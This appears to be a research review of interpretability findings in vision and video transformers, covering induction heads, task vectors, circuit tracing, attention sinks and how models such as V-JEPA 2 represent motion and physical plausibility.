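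Steering in a straight line can fail in language models for the same reason that Fel and colleagues give for images. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied a language model whose predicted numbers followed a bell curve. Adding a vector that pointed towards activations for 700 moved the centre of the curve from 300 to 500, as intended, but made the curve much too wide. Steering through the activations for the values in between kept the curve's shape.

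Straight paths are often good enough for steering over short distances. *PersonaManifold* (2026) found that the straight path between some pairs of personas in a language model crossed regions with no real activations and produced incoherent behaviour. For other pairs, the straight path nearly matched the curved one, and ordinary steering needed no correction.

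## Do induction heads and other attention circuits recur in vision models?

Probes and sparse autoencoders show what a token's vector contains, but not how the information got there. Only attention moves information between a transformer's tokens, and the best-understood attention circuit in language models is the induction head. There appears to be no published test for induction heads in an image or video transformer. The closest evidence, from vision models that pick up a task from an example, points to a different mechanism. Researchers have found other attention patterns in vision models, and one, the attention sink, clearly occurs in language models too.

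### How two heads complete a pattern

When a text contains "A B" and later "A" again, two attention heads in different layers can together predict that "B" comes next.

| Head | Token it updates | Token it attends to | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head, earlier layer | B | The first A, because it is one position back | A mark that A came before |
| Induction head, later layer | The second A | B, because B's mark matches the current token | B's identity, in a form that raises the score of B |

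The previous-token head attends by position, whatever the tokens are. The induction head matches content, so the earlier "A B" can be any distance back. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes the same steps with matrices. The previous-token head stores A at B's position as Φ₁A, and the induction head's key matrix matches Φ₁A with A. The induction head's value and output matrices then turn B into the direction that the output head scores as B.

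An induction head continues the sequence A B … A with B, which requires more than one attention layer. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that B and the second A share no information at first, so the second A has nothing to match until an earlier layer has copied information about the first A to B's position. *Talking Heads* (2024) examines a pair of heads in GPT-2 that work this way, where a head in layer 4 copies the information and a head in layer 5 reads it.

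In large models it is hard to trace these steps through the weights, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by their behaviour. They used a string of random tokens r₁ … r_n followed by a copy of itself, r′₁ … r′_n. An induction head must attend to the right place, which researchers usually measure as

prefix-matching score = average over i of the attention from r′_i to r_i+1

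It must also copy, meaning its output raises the score of the token it attends to. Because the tokens are random, word pairs memorised in training do not help.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and disabled individual heads more than 50,000 times. They found strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in small models without feed-forward layers, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. They also suggested that the same heads complete looser patterns, in which a later token only resembles an earlier one. This matters for images because two patches are almost never identical.

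### What an image or a video would have to supply

The mechanism needs an ordered sequence, a meaningful "previous token", tokens that recur at least approximately, and training that rewards copying.

| Requirement | Image classifier with bidirectional attention | Autoregressive video model |
|---|---|---|
| Order | None, since every patch can attend to every other | Patch by patch and frame by frame |
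| Previous token | Position is available, but no neighbour comes "before" | The patch to the left, or the end of the row above |
| Recurring tokens | Similar patches, rarely identical ones | Identical tokens are possible if the model uses a fixed codebook |
| Reward for copying | None directly, since training scores only the label | Yes, since training scores every next token and much of a scene stays the same |

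An ordinary image classifier therefore has little use for an induction head. Masked autoencoders such as MAE and VideoMAE are an intermediate case. They don't predict patches in order, but they must fill in hidden ones, which they could do by finding a place with similar surroundings and copying what is there. A head that did this would be a fair two-dimensional counterpart to an induction head, though it would look different from one in text, as Joseph expected.

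Prefix matching may not require training that rewards copying from the context. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) found that without that reward, prefix matching in language models became weaker but did not disappear. Some of the tendency was there before training. Inserting previous-token information from a partly trained model into one with random weights raised the highest prefix-matching score from 0.076 to 0.122.

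Video models meet all four requirements, but they also have an easier way to copy. In *Video In-context Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained a causal transformer called VidIT that represents each frame as 256 tokens from a fixed codebook. If nothing moves, the next token is the same as the one at that spot in the previous frame, 255 positions before the current token. A head could copy it by distance alone, without matching any content, which would be useful but wouldn't be induction. *HeadCast* (2026) describes heads of roughly this kind in an autoregressive video generator, where they attend to the same small neighbourhood in each earlier frame.

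### Learning a task from one example picture

Olsson and colleagues were interested in induction heads because they might explain how models learn from their prompts. Some vision models can also learn from their prompts. MAE-VQGAN, a masked autoencoder, receives an image divided into quarters. The top half shows an example, such as a photograph and a mask of its main object. The bottom left shows a new photograph, and the model fills in the bottom right.

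Hojel, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Visual Task Vectors*, asked whether the model condenses the example into a compact code for the task. They used four tasks: separating an object from its background, brightening a dark image, filling in a missing region and adding colour. For each task they ran the model on 100 prompts and averaged every attention head's output at every token. They also gave each activation a score:

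task score = variance across all tasks / average variance within one task

The highest-scoring head listed, in layer 26, scored 2.17. Its activations grouped by task with a silhouette of 0.36, where 1 would mean tight, well-separated clusters. Two low-scoring heads scored about 0.02, and their activations did not group by task, with silhouettes of roughly −0.05 and −0.03.

A high score could also reflect something superficial, such as the colours typical of a task, so Hojel and colleagues' main experiment was an intervention. They removed the worked example from the image, gave the model only the new photograph, and replaced some of the head outputs with their averages for the task. The model's 512 heads allow 2⁵¹² selections of whole heads alone, so they searched for a good one with reinforcement learning, using ten images per task and 320 runs of the model at each of 600 steps. With these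 replacements, the model did the tasks better than it had with a worked example and used 22.5 per cent less computation.

These averages, called task vectors, can therefore stand in for the example. This is evidence that the model uses such activations, but it shows only that they are sufficient, not that the model normally relies on the same ones. The comparison with ordinary prompting also favors the task vectors, because they combine 100 prompts instead of one and the search selected where to insert them by checking the model's output against correct answers.

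The result has a close parallel in language models. The heads that Yin and Steinhardt found to matter most for in-context learning, called function-vector heads, also encode the task. To find these heads, they gave a language model examples with shuffled answers, inserted one head's average output from correct prompts, and measured how much this helped the model answer correctly. In seven of the twelve models they studied, the top 2 per cent of heads by this measure did not overlap with the top 2 per cent of induction heads. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent.

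The two kinds of head still behaved somewhat alike, so Yin and Steinhardt disabled each kind while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, while disabling function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. Olsson and colleagues had reached a different conclusion partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smaller models.

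Function-vector heads, which matter most when language models learn a task from examples, have a counterpart in the task vectors of the vision model MAE-VQGAN. This model processes all its patches at once, so its task vectors can't depend on an ordinary induction head. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads in language models start out as induction heads during training, and they suspect that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn function-vector heads. Even if they are right, MAE-VQGAN must have learned its task vectors another way.

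Vision-language models add only limited evidence. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) gave such models worked examples with pictures, then blacked out the pictures. Most models performed about as well without them, which suggests that they had learned mainly from the accompanying text.

### A video model that imitates a demonstration

VidIT is better suited to testing for induction because it predicts one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues trained it on ordinary clips and never showed it a demonstration followed by a separate scene. To test it, they joined eight frames of a demonstration to four frames from another video and had VidIT generate four more. These clips came from a collection of videos of people handling objects. To measure success, they used a video classifier to identify the action in the generated frames and a probe to identify it from VidIT's last-layer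 vectors.

| Demonstration | Correct action, from the generated frames | Correct action, from the model's vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 29.6% |
| Random clip | 22.7% | 28.3% |
| Clip of the same action | 24.7% | 36.7% |

The imitation looks much stronger when measured with the probe than with the classifier. VidIT's vectors can take in information from the demonstration through attention, so a probe could detect the demonstrated action in them even if the generated frames don't show it. Human ratings give some support for real imitation. Ten people saw pairs of videos generated from the same scene with opposite demonstrations, such as pulling an object left or right, and rated how well the videos differed in the intended way. VidIT averaged 3.01 out of 5, and the best of three other models averaged 2.11.

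Zhang and colleagues also plotted attention in the last layer. New frames attended mostly to the moving object, and successful imitations attended more to the demonstration than failed ones did. This is consistent with induction, but also with almost any other mechanism that uses the demonstration. They averaged attention over all the heads, so the plots can't show a pair of heads with different functions. They also didn't change anything inside the model.

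### A test that would settle it

Researchers have already applied the standard test for induction heads beyond text. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) calculates prefix-matching scores separately for speech and text tokens. *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) identifies induction heads with random text, then blocks their attention to speech and compares the drop in performance with the effect of blocking random heads. But these speech systems contain language models, so they may have inherited the heads from them. *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL* (2024) also can't show whether induction heads emerge without a language model, because they are built into its agent.

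A video model like VidIT, with causal attention and a fixed codebook, would be a good subject. So would IRIS, in which some heads are known to track objects. The test could have four steps:

1. Give the model a random string of codebook entries twice and compute every head's prefix-matching score. Do this for many string lengths. A VidIT head that always attends 255 tokens back would get a perfect score for a string of 256 tokens and a low one for most other lengths, while an induction head would score well at all of them.
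2. Pass each high-scoring head's output through the output head to check that it raises the score of the token it attends to.
3. Remove the output of the suspected previous-token heads and check whether the later heads lose their place.
4. Disable the induction heads on real video, with random heads from the same layers as a control. Predictions should suffer most where an object returns after an absence of unpredictable length.

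The first step also needs an untrained copy of the model as a control, because even untrained language models show slight prefix matching. It should use real clips as well, since a random string of codebook entries would look like coloured noise, far from anything in the training data. In the speech study, heads that scored highly on random sequences behaved similarly on well-formed ones, but this may not hold for video.

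The fourth step should include imitation. If imitation still works without the induction heads, video models would resemble the larger language models, which rely mostly on other heads.

### Tracing whole circuits through a vision transformer

Other researchers have searched vision transformers for whatever circuits they contain. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) adapted a language-model technique for finding which connections between components a behaviour depends on. Their version, Vi-CD, needs pairs of images that differ only in the object of interest. To make such a pair from a photo of a zebra, they cut the animal out and had another model fill the gap with plausible background. This deals with the long-standing problem of corrupting an image without making it look unnatural.

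Let r_u(x) be what component u adds to the residual stream for the original image x, and x̃ the image without the zebra. Each later component then receives

input = sum of r_u(x) over connections in the circuit + sum of r_u(x̃) over all other connections

Vi-CD starts with every connection in the circuit and tries removing them one by one. If removing a connection barely changes the score for "zebra", Vi-CD leaves that connection out.

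In a ViT-B classifier, circuits for single classes used fewer than 10 per cent of the model's connections and still classified images of their class with nearly perfect accuracy. The best competing method needed circuits about ten times as large for similar accuracy. The test used only images of each circuit's own class, so it doesn't show whether the zebra circuit would also label a horse as a zebra. Circuits for similar classes, such as two breeds of corgi or revolvers and rifles, shared more of their connections.

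Repeated searches for the same class returned different circuits. Their overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.6 to 0.8. Żukowska and colleagues think the model has several partly redundant ways to recognise a class. If they are right, a diagram of a single circuit shows only one of several that could recognise the class.

The best evidence that the circuits matter comes from steering. CLIP can misclassify an object when the picture has a misleading word on it. Żukowska and colleagues used 13 such words to find circuits for this error, then removed the direction associated with the attack from the components in each circuit. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Random circuits of the same size did not have this effect. In another test, steering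 with circuits found on photographs of weapons more than halved CLIP's errors on captions with inserted words related to danger. These captions played no part in finding the circuits, so the result is a step towards the grade of prediction.

In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), Kim, Kim and colleagues traced SAE features instead of components. They trained SAEs at every layer of a ViT classifier, CLIP and DINOv2, and labelled 6,600 features by hand. They then used gradients to estimate how strongly each feature affects those in the next layer, and worked backwards from the model's answer, keeping only the most important features.

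The faithfulness score measures how much of the model's answer a circuit reproduces, averaged over circuits of different sizes. It was 94.1 per cent for the ViT, 85.1 for DINOv2 and 82.3 for CLIP, compared with about 30 for random sets of features. For one type of feature, the ViT's circuit can also be compared with an older one from InceptionV1. In the ViT, colour-contrast features feed line detectors, which feed curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1. This is good evidence that a circuit recurs across very different vision architectures, though this one has no direct counterpart in text.

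The method also found a false cue in the circuit for "freight car", which included a feature for graffiti because graffiti often appears on freight cars in ImageNet. In a test on seven classes with known false cues, Kim and colleagues used a single image per class to find a feature for the false cue, then removed that feature. The model's score for telling images of the real object from images with only the false cue rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary accuracy hardly changed.

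Neither method, as used in these studies, could have found an induction head. To save computation, Vi-CD treats all the heads in a layer as a single receiver, so it can't show that one particular head feeds another. Kim and colleagues average each feature over all tokens and bypass the attention layers, which removes the information about which token attended to which. So the absence of induction heads from published vision circuits is not evidence that vision models lack them.

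### Comparing two objects

An induction head has to recognise that two tokens match, and vision transformers can learn to do something similar with objects. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained models to decide whether two simple objects have the same shape and colour. In a harder task, the models saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs had the same relation, either both matching or both differing. Each object fitted within one patch or a block of four. Fine-tuned versions of CLIP and DINOv2 were at least 97 per cent accurate on both tasks.

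In CLIP, patches first attended mostly to patches of the same object, and this attention peaked in layer 3. Attention between the two objects of a pair peaked in layer 5 or 6, depending on the task. In the harder task, attention between the pairs came next. A person might solve the problem in the same order. Some video encoders have heads that attend only to nearby patches.

The researchers then intervened at both stages. In the early layers, they could replace an object's colour without affecting its shape, or the reverse, and the model's answer changed accordingly. From layer 5 onwards this no longer worked, presumably because the model had already made the comparison. For the harder task, they trained linear probes to detect whether a pair matched. These were highly accurate from about layer 5 to the end of the network, but adding the probe's direction for "different" to a matching pair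 reliably changed the answer only at layer 5 and had little effect in deeper layers.

The comparison was partly abstract, since it still worked when the researchers replaced an object's colour or shape with the sum of two familiar ones, but failed with random vectors. An induction head in text works with any token in the vocabulary, but the model was trained on that vocabulary, so this limit may not be a real difference.

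Whether these stages appear depends heavily on training. Lepori and colleagues found them in CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained on ImageNet labels. They did not find them in DINO on the harder task, or in a model trained from scratch on the simpler task. A model trained from scratch on the harder task was 50.1 per cent accurate, no better than chance. Its accuracy rose to 94.1 per cent with two added training terms, one to separate colour from shape and one to encourage attention in the right order.

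The study located stages of processing rather than individual heads, so it doesn't show that the comparison uses the same key-matching step as an induction head. After layer 6, object patches attended almost entirely to a few patches in the background. Lepori and colleagues suggest that the model may have moved its processing into these patches, using them as registers.

### Attention sinks and registers

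A head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no token is relevant. Suppose a head gives two ordinary tokens match scores of 0 and a third token a score of 5. The third token then gets 98.7 per cent of the attention and the others get 0.7 per cent each. If the third token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Without that token, the other two would get 50 per cent each, and the head would add a mixture of their value vectors even though neither token is relevant. A token that absorbs attention in this way, regardless of the input, is called an attention sink.

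*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) credits Xiao and colleagues with discovering attention sinks in language models and Darcet and colleagues with discovering the same pattern in vision transformers, both in 2024 papers. Darcet's group had noticed that some patches in uninformative areas, such as plain background, had vectors far larger than the rest. They trained the model with added registers, the spare tokens that some versions of DINOv2 have. The large vectors then appeared in the registers instead, so the background patches could represent the background. According to *OccamToken* (2026), Jiang and colleagues later showed that redirecting the large activations to an extra token has a similar effect in an already trained model, without retraining. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, stresses that registers move the sinks rather than remove them.

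In language models, sinks usually come with massive activations, a few entries in a token's vector that are far larger than the others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that these appear abruptly in one layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that sinks and massive activations coincide largely because modern transformers rescale each vector before a layer and not after it. Without that design choice, the two no longer occurred together. Massive activations stay nearly constant across layers and act much like fixed parameters, while sinks change what individual heads output and bias them towards nearby tokens.

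Interventions show that vision transformers use their sinks in two ways. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) found that the CLS token tends to be the sink in early layers and certain patches in deeper ones. For sinks that work as in the example above, zeroing their value vectors made no difference, but giving them an ordinary token's value, or removing the attention to them, disrupted the model. Other sinks broadcast a shared update to many tokens, and zeroing their value vectors substantially changed the later patch vectors. In a DINOv2 model with registers, the registers took over most of both roles.

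Attention sinks recur more clearly in vision models than the other attention patterns discussed here. They appear in DINOv2, which learned without text, so they can't come from language. HeadCast's video generator also has sink heads, which attend mostly to the first block of frames. Sinks probably recur because they solve a problem created by attention itself, which all these models share, whereas induction also depends on the order of the tokens and the training objective.

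Vision-language models are a partial exception, because they inherit a sink from their language model. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* reports that some image tokens also act as sinks. When the researchers removed such a sink in models with full attention, its share of the attention went to the inherited text sink rather than to the object in question. The attention map changed, but the answers stayed nearly the same. We therefore can't conclude from a bright spot on an empty wall that the wall influenced the answer, or from a cleaner map that the model pays more attention to the object.

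*One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes a robot policy whose design accounts for attention sinks. To understand the policy's failures, its developers plotted where its action tokens attended in three camera views. They then gave each camera's image encoder eight registers, added spare tokens elsewhere in the model, and built a learned sink into every attention layer. In their example of the new design, a robot is making popcorn, and attention follows the bag it is reaching for. The developers say they chose the numbers of extra tokens fairly arbitrarily. The tidier attention map alone also doesn't show that the robot acts on what the map highlights.

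## How do video models represent motion and physical plausibility?

A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is rolling, so a video model has to compare frames to detect its direction. Each of the model's tokens covers only a few frames, so it needs attention to track a movement through a whole clip. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the resulting motion representations, and examines the video encoders V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 layer by layer. It concludes that these models represent motion very differently from the way language models represent a behaviour such as refusing a request. The layer-by-layer findings are fairly solid, but the contrast with language models relies on results from different methods.

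### Where plausibility becomes readable

IntPhys is a collection of computer-generated videos in matched pairs. One video in each pair shows a possible event, and the other shows an impossible one, such as an object vanishing, turning from a cube into a cone or suddenly reversing its path. The two differ only at a single point in time, so colour or texture does little to distinguish them. Joseph and colleagues averaged the patch tokens at each layer and trained a linear probe to classify videos as possible or impossible.

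In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2 that Joseph and colleagues tested, accuracy stayed near chance (50 per cent) for about the first third of the layers, then rose sharply to between 85 and 95 per cent. They call this transition the Physics Emergence Zone. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar rise, but smaller versions did not reliably show one. Accuracy also jumped for detecting shuffled frames, but not for object counting, ImageNet classification or action recognition. The zone therefore seems to be specific to tasks that depend on the order of events across a clip.

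Probe accuracy peaked in the middle third of the network and declined towards the output. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the last layers serve the training objective, which doesn't require them to preserve details about each object. Probing only the final layer would therefore underestimate what the encoder represents.

Other work supports the late emergence more than the decline. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026) probed V-JEPA, VideoMAE and the video generator LTX-Video at four depths, and generally found plausibility hardest to read from the early layers. One test used pairs of very similar videos and counted a pair only if the probe classified both correctly. For V-JEPA 2, a nonlinear probe succeeded on 52 per cent of pairs a quarter of the way through the network and 86 per cent at the last layer, so this test showed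 no decline. The results also depended heavily on the type of probe. The best linear probe succeeded on only 48 per cent of pairs, while a probe that could combine tokens across time reached 94 per cent.

A model does not necessarily compute plausibility in the layers where it is easy to read. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, studied video generators that, like DIAMOND, work by removing noise. In a version of the generator Wan with 30 blocks of layers, plausibility was most readable at block 22. The researchers also corrupted one block at a time during video generation, and plausibility fell most when that block was among the first nine. They measured this drop with a probe, so the comparison still depends partly on what a probe can read.

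### Speed is readable before direction

Joseph and colleagues generated 392 short clips of a ball rolling in a straight line, filmed from above, covering every combination of eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only at the Physics Emergence Zone. This may be because each V-JEPA 2 token covers two frames, which could be enough to register how much has changed, while finding the ball's direction requires comparing tokens.

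Probes could also read acceleration from early layers. Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against an internal physics engine that first calculates velocity and then derives acceleration from it. Their acceleration clips don't really support that conclusion. In each clip, the ball started at rest and accelerated at a constant rate for the same length of time, so the distance it covered was proportional to its acceleration. A probe could have recovered the acceleration from the distance or the average speed.

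In the 24-layer version of V-JEPA 2, direction also became readable from individual patches at the zone, between layers 7 and 8. In earlier layers, a probe had to combine weak signals from many patches, and a probe trained on one half of the frame did poorly on the other half. Video generators seem to work differently. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) probed three of them, Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0, on simulated scenes with balls. Probes read a ball's motion better from the tokens on and just around it, 1 to 2 per cent of the total, than from the average of all tokens.

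### Suppressing local attention

In the zone's layers, some attention heads attend unusually strongly to patches that are close in space and time. To test whether this local attention matters, Joseph and colleagues zeroed all attention to tokens within a certain distance in these layers and rescaled the remaining attention weights. In the table, one time step is two frames. A perfect R² for direction is 1, and chance accuracy for plausibility is 50 per cent.

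| Attention removed | Direction (R²) | Plausibility | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Up to 7 patches away | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Up to 3 time steps away | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| Up to 3 patches and 1 time step, combined | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| Up to 13 patches and 6 time steps, combined | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

In the fourth row, direction is almost unreadable but ImageNet accuracy has barely changed, so the intervention did not simply break the network. Removing much more attention, as in the last row, damaged everything.

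The table only partly supports Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that direction and plausibility depend on a shared mechanism. Removing attention to nearby time steps reduced the plausibility score almost to chance but left the direction score at 0.83. The combined removal in the fourth row nearly eliminated direction but left plausibility well above chance. Both depend on local attention, but apparently in different ways. The experiment shows that V-JEPA 2 needs local attention to make direction readable, but not that later layers use the direction.

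### Do direction and plausibility share a subspace?

A model that judged plausibility from motion might represent the two along related directions. To check, Joseph and colleagues collected the weights of many direction probes, which together span a subspace A, and those of many plausibility probes, which span a subspace B. The share of B that lies within A has a simple expected value if the two are unrelated:

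expected overlap = (dimensions of A) / (dimensions of the whole space)

At layer 8, the direction subspace had 136 of the 1,024 dimensions and the plausibility subspace had 15. Random subspaces of these sizes would be expected to overlap by 13.3 per cent, and the measured overlap was 12.9 per cent. Results at other layers were similar, so by this measure the two subspaces are no more related than random ones.

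This does not rule out all reuse of direction in judging plausibility, although Joseph and colleagues say it does. The direction probes were trained on scenes of a ball seen from above, and the plausibility probes on quite different scenes. Sonthalia and colleagues found that even the step from "two" to "three" in a model's representations often has unrelated directions for different kinds of image, so a low overlap could partly reflect the change of scene. A model could also compare a ball's direction at two moments and represent a sudden reversal in a separate subspace. That signal would depend on the ball's direction without overlapping with the subspace that represents it.

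These probes all look for properties researchers chose in advance. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) tried to find structure in V-JEPA 2 without labels, by replacing each vector with the nearest of eight learned vectors, treated as symbols. Liu compared how often each symbol occurred in pairs of action categories chosen to differ in the angle of a grasp, the shape of an object or the timing of a movement. The differences were statistically significant but small. The symbols carried 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the category, which is about 4 to 12 per cent of the 1 bit that is enough to tell two categories apart. This is a fairer comparison than with the 3 bits that eight symbols can carry at most, which gives 1.2 to 3.9 per cent.

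Liu suggests that V-JEPA 2 represents different actions mostly through a shared core. But the model used only five of the eight symbols, and a code that coarse would lose most distinctions anyway. The action categories also differ in more than the intended property, as Liu acknowledges, so the study provides little evidence about specific physical variables.

### Why one push can't set a direction

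In V-JEPA 2, many feed-forward neurons at the end of the zone respond most strongly to one direction of motion θ and less as the ball turns away from it:

activation = b₀ + b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ

The neurons' preferred directions cover the full circle, so together they represent direction as a point on a ring.

Suppose a model stored direction as just two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ). To steer every ball upward, which is 90 degrees or (0, 1), we try adding a fixed amount to the second number.

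| Ball moves | Stored as | After adding 1 | After adding 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (0°) | (1, 0) | (1, 1), or 45° | (1, 5), or 79° |
| Left (180°) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1), or 135° | (−1, 5), or 101° |
| Down (270°) | (0, −1) | (0, 0), no direction | (0, 4), or 90° |

The small push turns two of the balls only halfway and erases the direction of the third. The large push gets all of them within about 11 degrees of the target, but the resulting points lie four or five times as far from the centre as any real direction. An exact change has to set both numbers, and the vector to add depends on where the ball was heading:

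(cos 90° − cos θ, sin 90° − sin θ)

Speed is different, because a single axis can represent it from slow to fast.

### How many directions does the steering need?

The ring explains why pushing along one axis fails, but Joseph and colleagues found that setting both the sine and the cosine of the direction was not enough either. Each of their direction probes predicts both, so one probe already covers a plane. They trained a probe, removed its plane from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until they could no longer read direction. They estimate that direction takes up roughly 40 to 50 independent features at the zone and up to 80 near the output, and that plausibility takes up about 20.

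To steer, they changed the part of the activation in the combined subspace so that every probe predicted the target angle, and left the rest unchanged. With a single probe, the error at layer 8 stayed above 80 degrees, about what it would be without steering. With all the probes together, it fell below 0.5 degrees.

That last figure is close to guaranteed, because the method solves for activations that make those probes output the right answer. In a fairer test, reported in the appendix, Joseph and colleagues trained the steering probes on 240 videos and a separate probe on 103 others, then steered the second group towards 90 degrees. The average error measured by the separate probe fell from 82.9 to 11.9 degrees with 20 steering probes, but stayed above 50 degrees with one to five.

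The edits therefore change information that an independently trained probe can read. But the researchers measured the outcome by applying a probe to the edited activations. They did not check whether the edits changed the output of V-JEPA 2's predictor, which estimates the vectors of hidden parts of a video. So the steering result is evidence about what is decodable, although they present it as a test of causal effect.

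The number of probes may also overstate how complicated the representation is. Suppose a layer stores direction twice, as (cos θ, sin θ, cos θ, sin θ), with less noise in the first copy. The first probe may use only that copy. Once that copy is removed, a second probe can use the other, so the method counts two planes even though the activations vary within only one. Changing only the first copy from right to up gives (0, 1, 1, 0), which a probe that averages the copies would read as 45 degrees. But adding the single vector (−1, 1, −1, 1), the difference between "up" and "right", would change both copies.

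Joseph and colleagues describe the direction code as redundant. The number of probes they could train before direction became unreadable varies with the procedure. At layer 8 of the same model, it was 25 in the steering test, but the 136 dimensions in the subspace comparison correspond to 68 probes.

### Is motion really harder to steer than refusal?

Joseph and colleagues contrast their result with work by Arditi and colleagues, who in 2024 added or removed a single direction to control whether language models refuse requests. The difference between video and text could explain the contrast, but refusal is also a simpler kind of variable than an angle, and the two groups counted directions differently.

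Language models, like video models, have circular representations. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) intervened on the circles for weekdays and months in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and found that the models use them for calculations such as which day comes two days after Monday.

Even when activations form a ring, the points between known values may not mean anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the weekday circle. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Moving part of the way from one day to the next also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for an event. Joseph and colleagues' ball moved in only eight directions, so their experiment can't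 show whether V-JEPA 2's ring is continuous. Clips of a ball moving at 22.5 degrees, between two of those directions, would be a simple test.

If the kind of variable matters, a yes-or-no property of videos should be easier to steer than an angle. Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, reports this for plausibility in a small VideoMAE. Adding one probe's weight vector w to the activations made the probe classify every test video as impossible, and subtracting it made every video possible. However, the probe that supplied the vector also judged the result. Ignoring its constant term, its score for an activation x becomes

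w · (x + αw/‖w‖) = w · x + α‖w‖

which any sufficiently large α will push past the threshold. Alam also found that adding the vector after layer 5 had no effect and concluded that the relevant representation was in layer 5 or earlier. But the probe read layer 5, which later layers can't influence.

Kneifl and colleagues provide much better evidence because they judged success by the generated videos. They chose random starting points from which a generator made a ball roll left, and shifted its activations towards a probe's "right" direction during the early, noisy part of generation. This made the ball roll right in some videos from all three generators, and more often than a prompt asking for rightward motion did. The prompt worked for 30 per cent of starting points in Wan and for 4 per cent or fewer in the other two. Shifting towards "left" never made the ball roll right. A random shift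 of the same size would have been a useful further control.

One probe can steer motion direction when the only options are left and right, but it used a separate vector for each token, and adding a single vector to all tokens did not work. This may be a real difference from refusal in language models, but it concerns where in the video the information is stored rather than how many dimensions an angle needs.

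Even refusal involves several directions when researchers calculate one for each type of request, though a single direction can still control most of it. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) calculated directions for eleven sets of requests that models decline, including harmful, incomplete and impossible ones. Most of the directions were only moderately similar, yet adding any of them increased refusal to about the same extent. Removing the direction for harmful requests mostly stopped safety refusals, but the models still declined 30 to 50 per cent of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing one direction calculated from a mixture of all eleven sets suppressed refusal broadly across the categories.

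Joseph and colleagues found dozens of features by removing information until none was readable. Arditi and colleagues computed a single direction as the difference between average activations for two sets of prompts, and tested it by its effect on the model's replies. Because the methods differ, the video and language results aren't directly comparable. The circular variable and the redundant copies could explain much of the difference in results, and there is little evidence that video itself is the cause. For a fairer comparison, researchers could add the average activation difference between "up" and "right" to every patch token, run the rest of V-JEPA 2, and check whether its predictor then predicts a ball moving up.

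### When does prediction error mean surprise?

The predictor's own error is already in use as a measure of physical understanding. If a video shows something impossible, the reasoning goes, the model should predict it badly. In general form, the error is

S = d(p(f_C(x), a), f_T(x))

The vectors f_C(x) represent the part of video x given to the predictor p, and f_T(x) represent the part it must predict. The predictor may also receive actions a, and d measures the distance between prediction and outcome. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) tests whether a large S indicates an impossible event.

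V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames from generated videos of a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In each setting, the ball then either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling.

| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

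The error was higher on average when the ball stopped, whether or not anything was there to stop it. If Hristov and colleagues had used only the opening, they would have concluded that the error detects impossible events.

They also set an alarm threshold on separate videos and applied it unchanged to 256 new scene layouts. Its balanced accuracy, which gives possible and impossible events equal weight, was 53.9 per cent, barely above chance. It wrongly flagged about 69 per cent of the possible events, including every ball that came to rest on the platform. A safety monitor that used such a threshold would often raise false alarms and still miss real violations.

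Other changes that have little to do with physics also affected the error. In clips from Physion++, a collection of simulated physical interactions, repeating a single frame gave a higher average error than the original moving video, and shifting the colours throughout a clip lowered the error. In that test, the encoder processed the whole clip before the predictor received its part of it, so information about the outcome could leak into the prediction, which was not a problem in the platform experiment.

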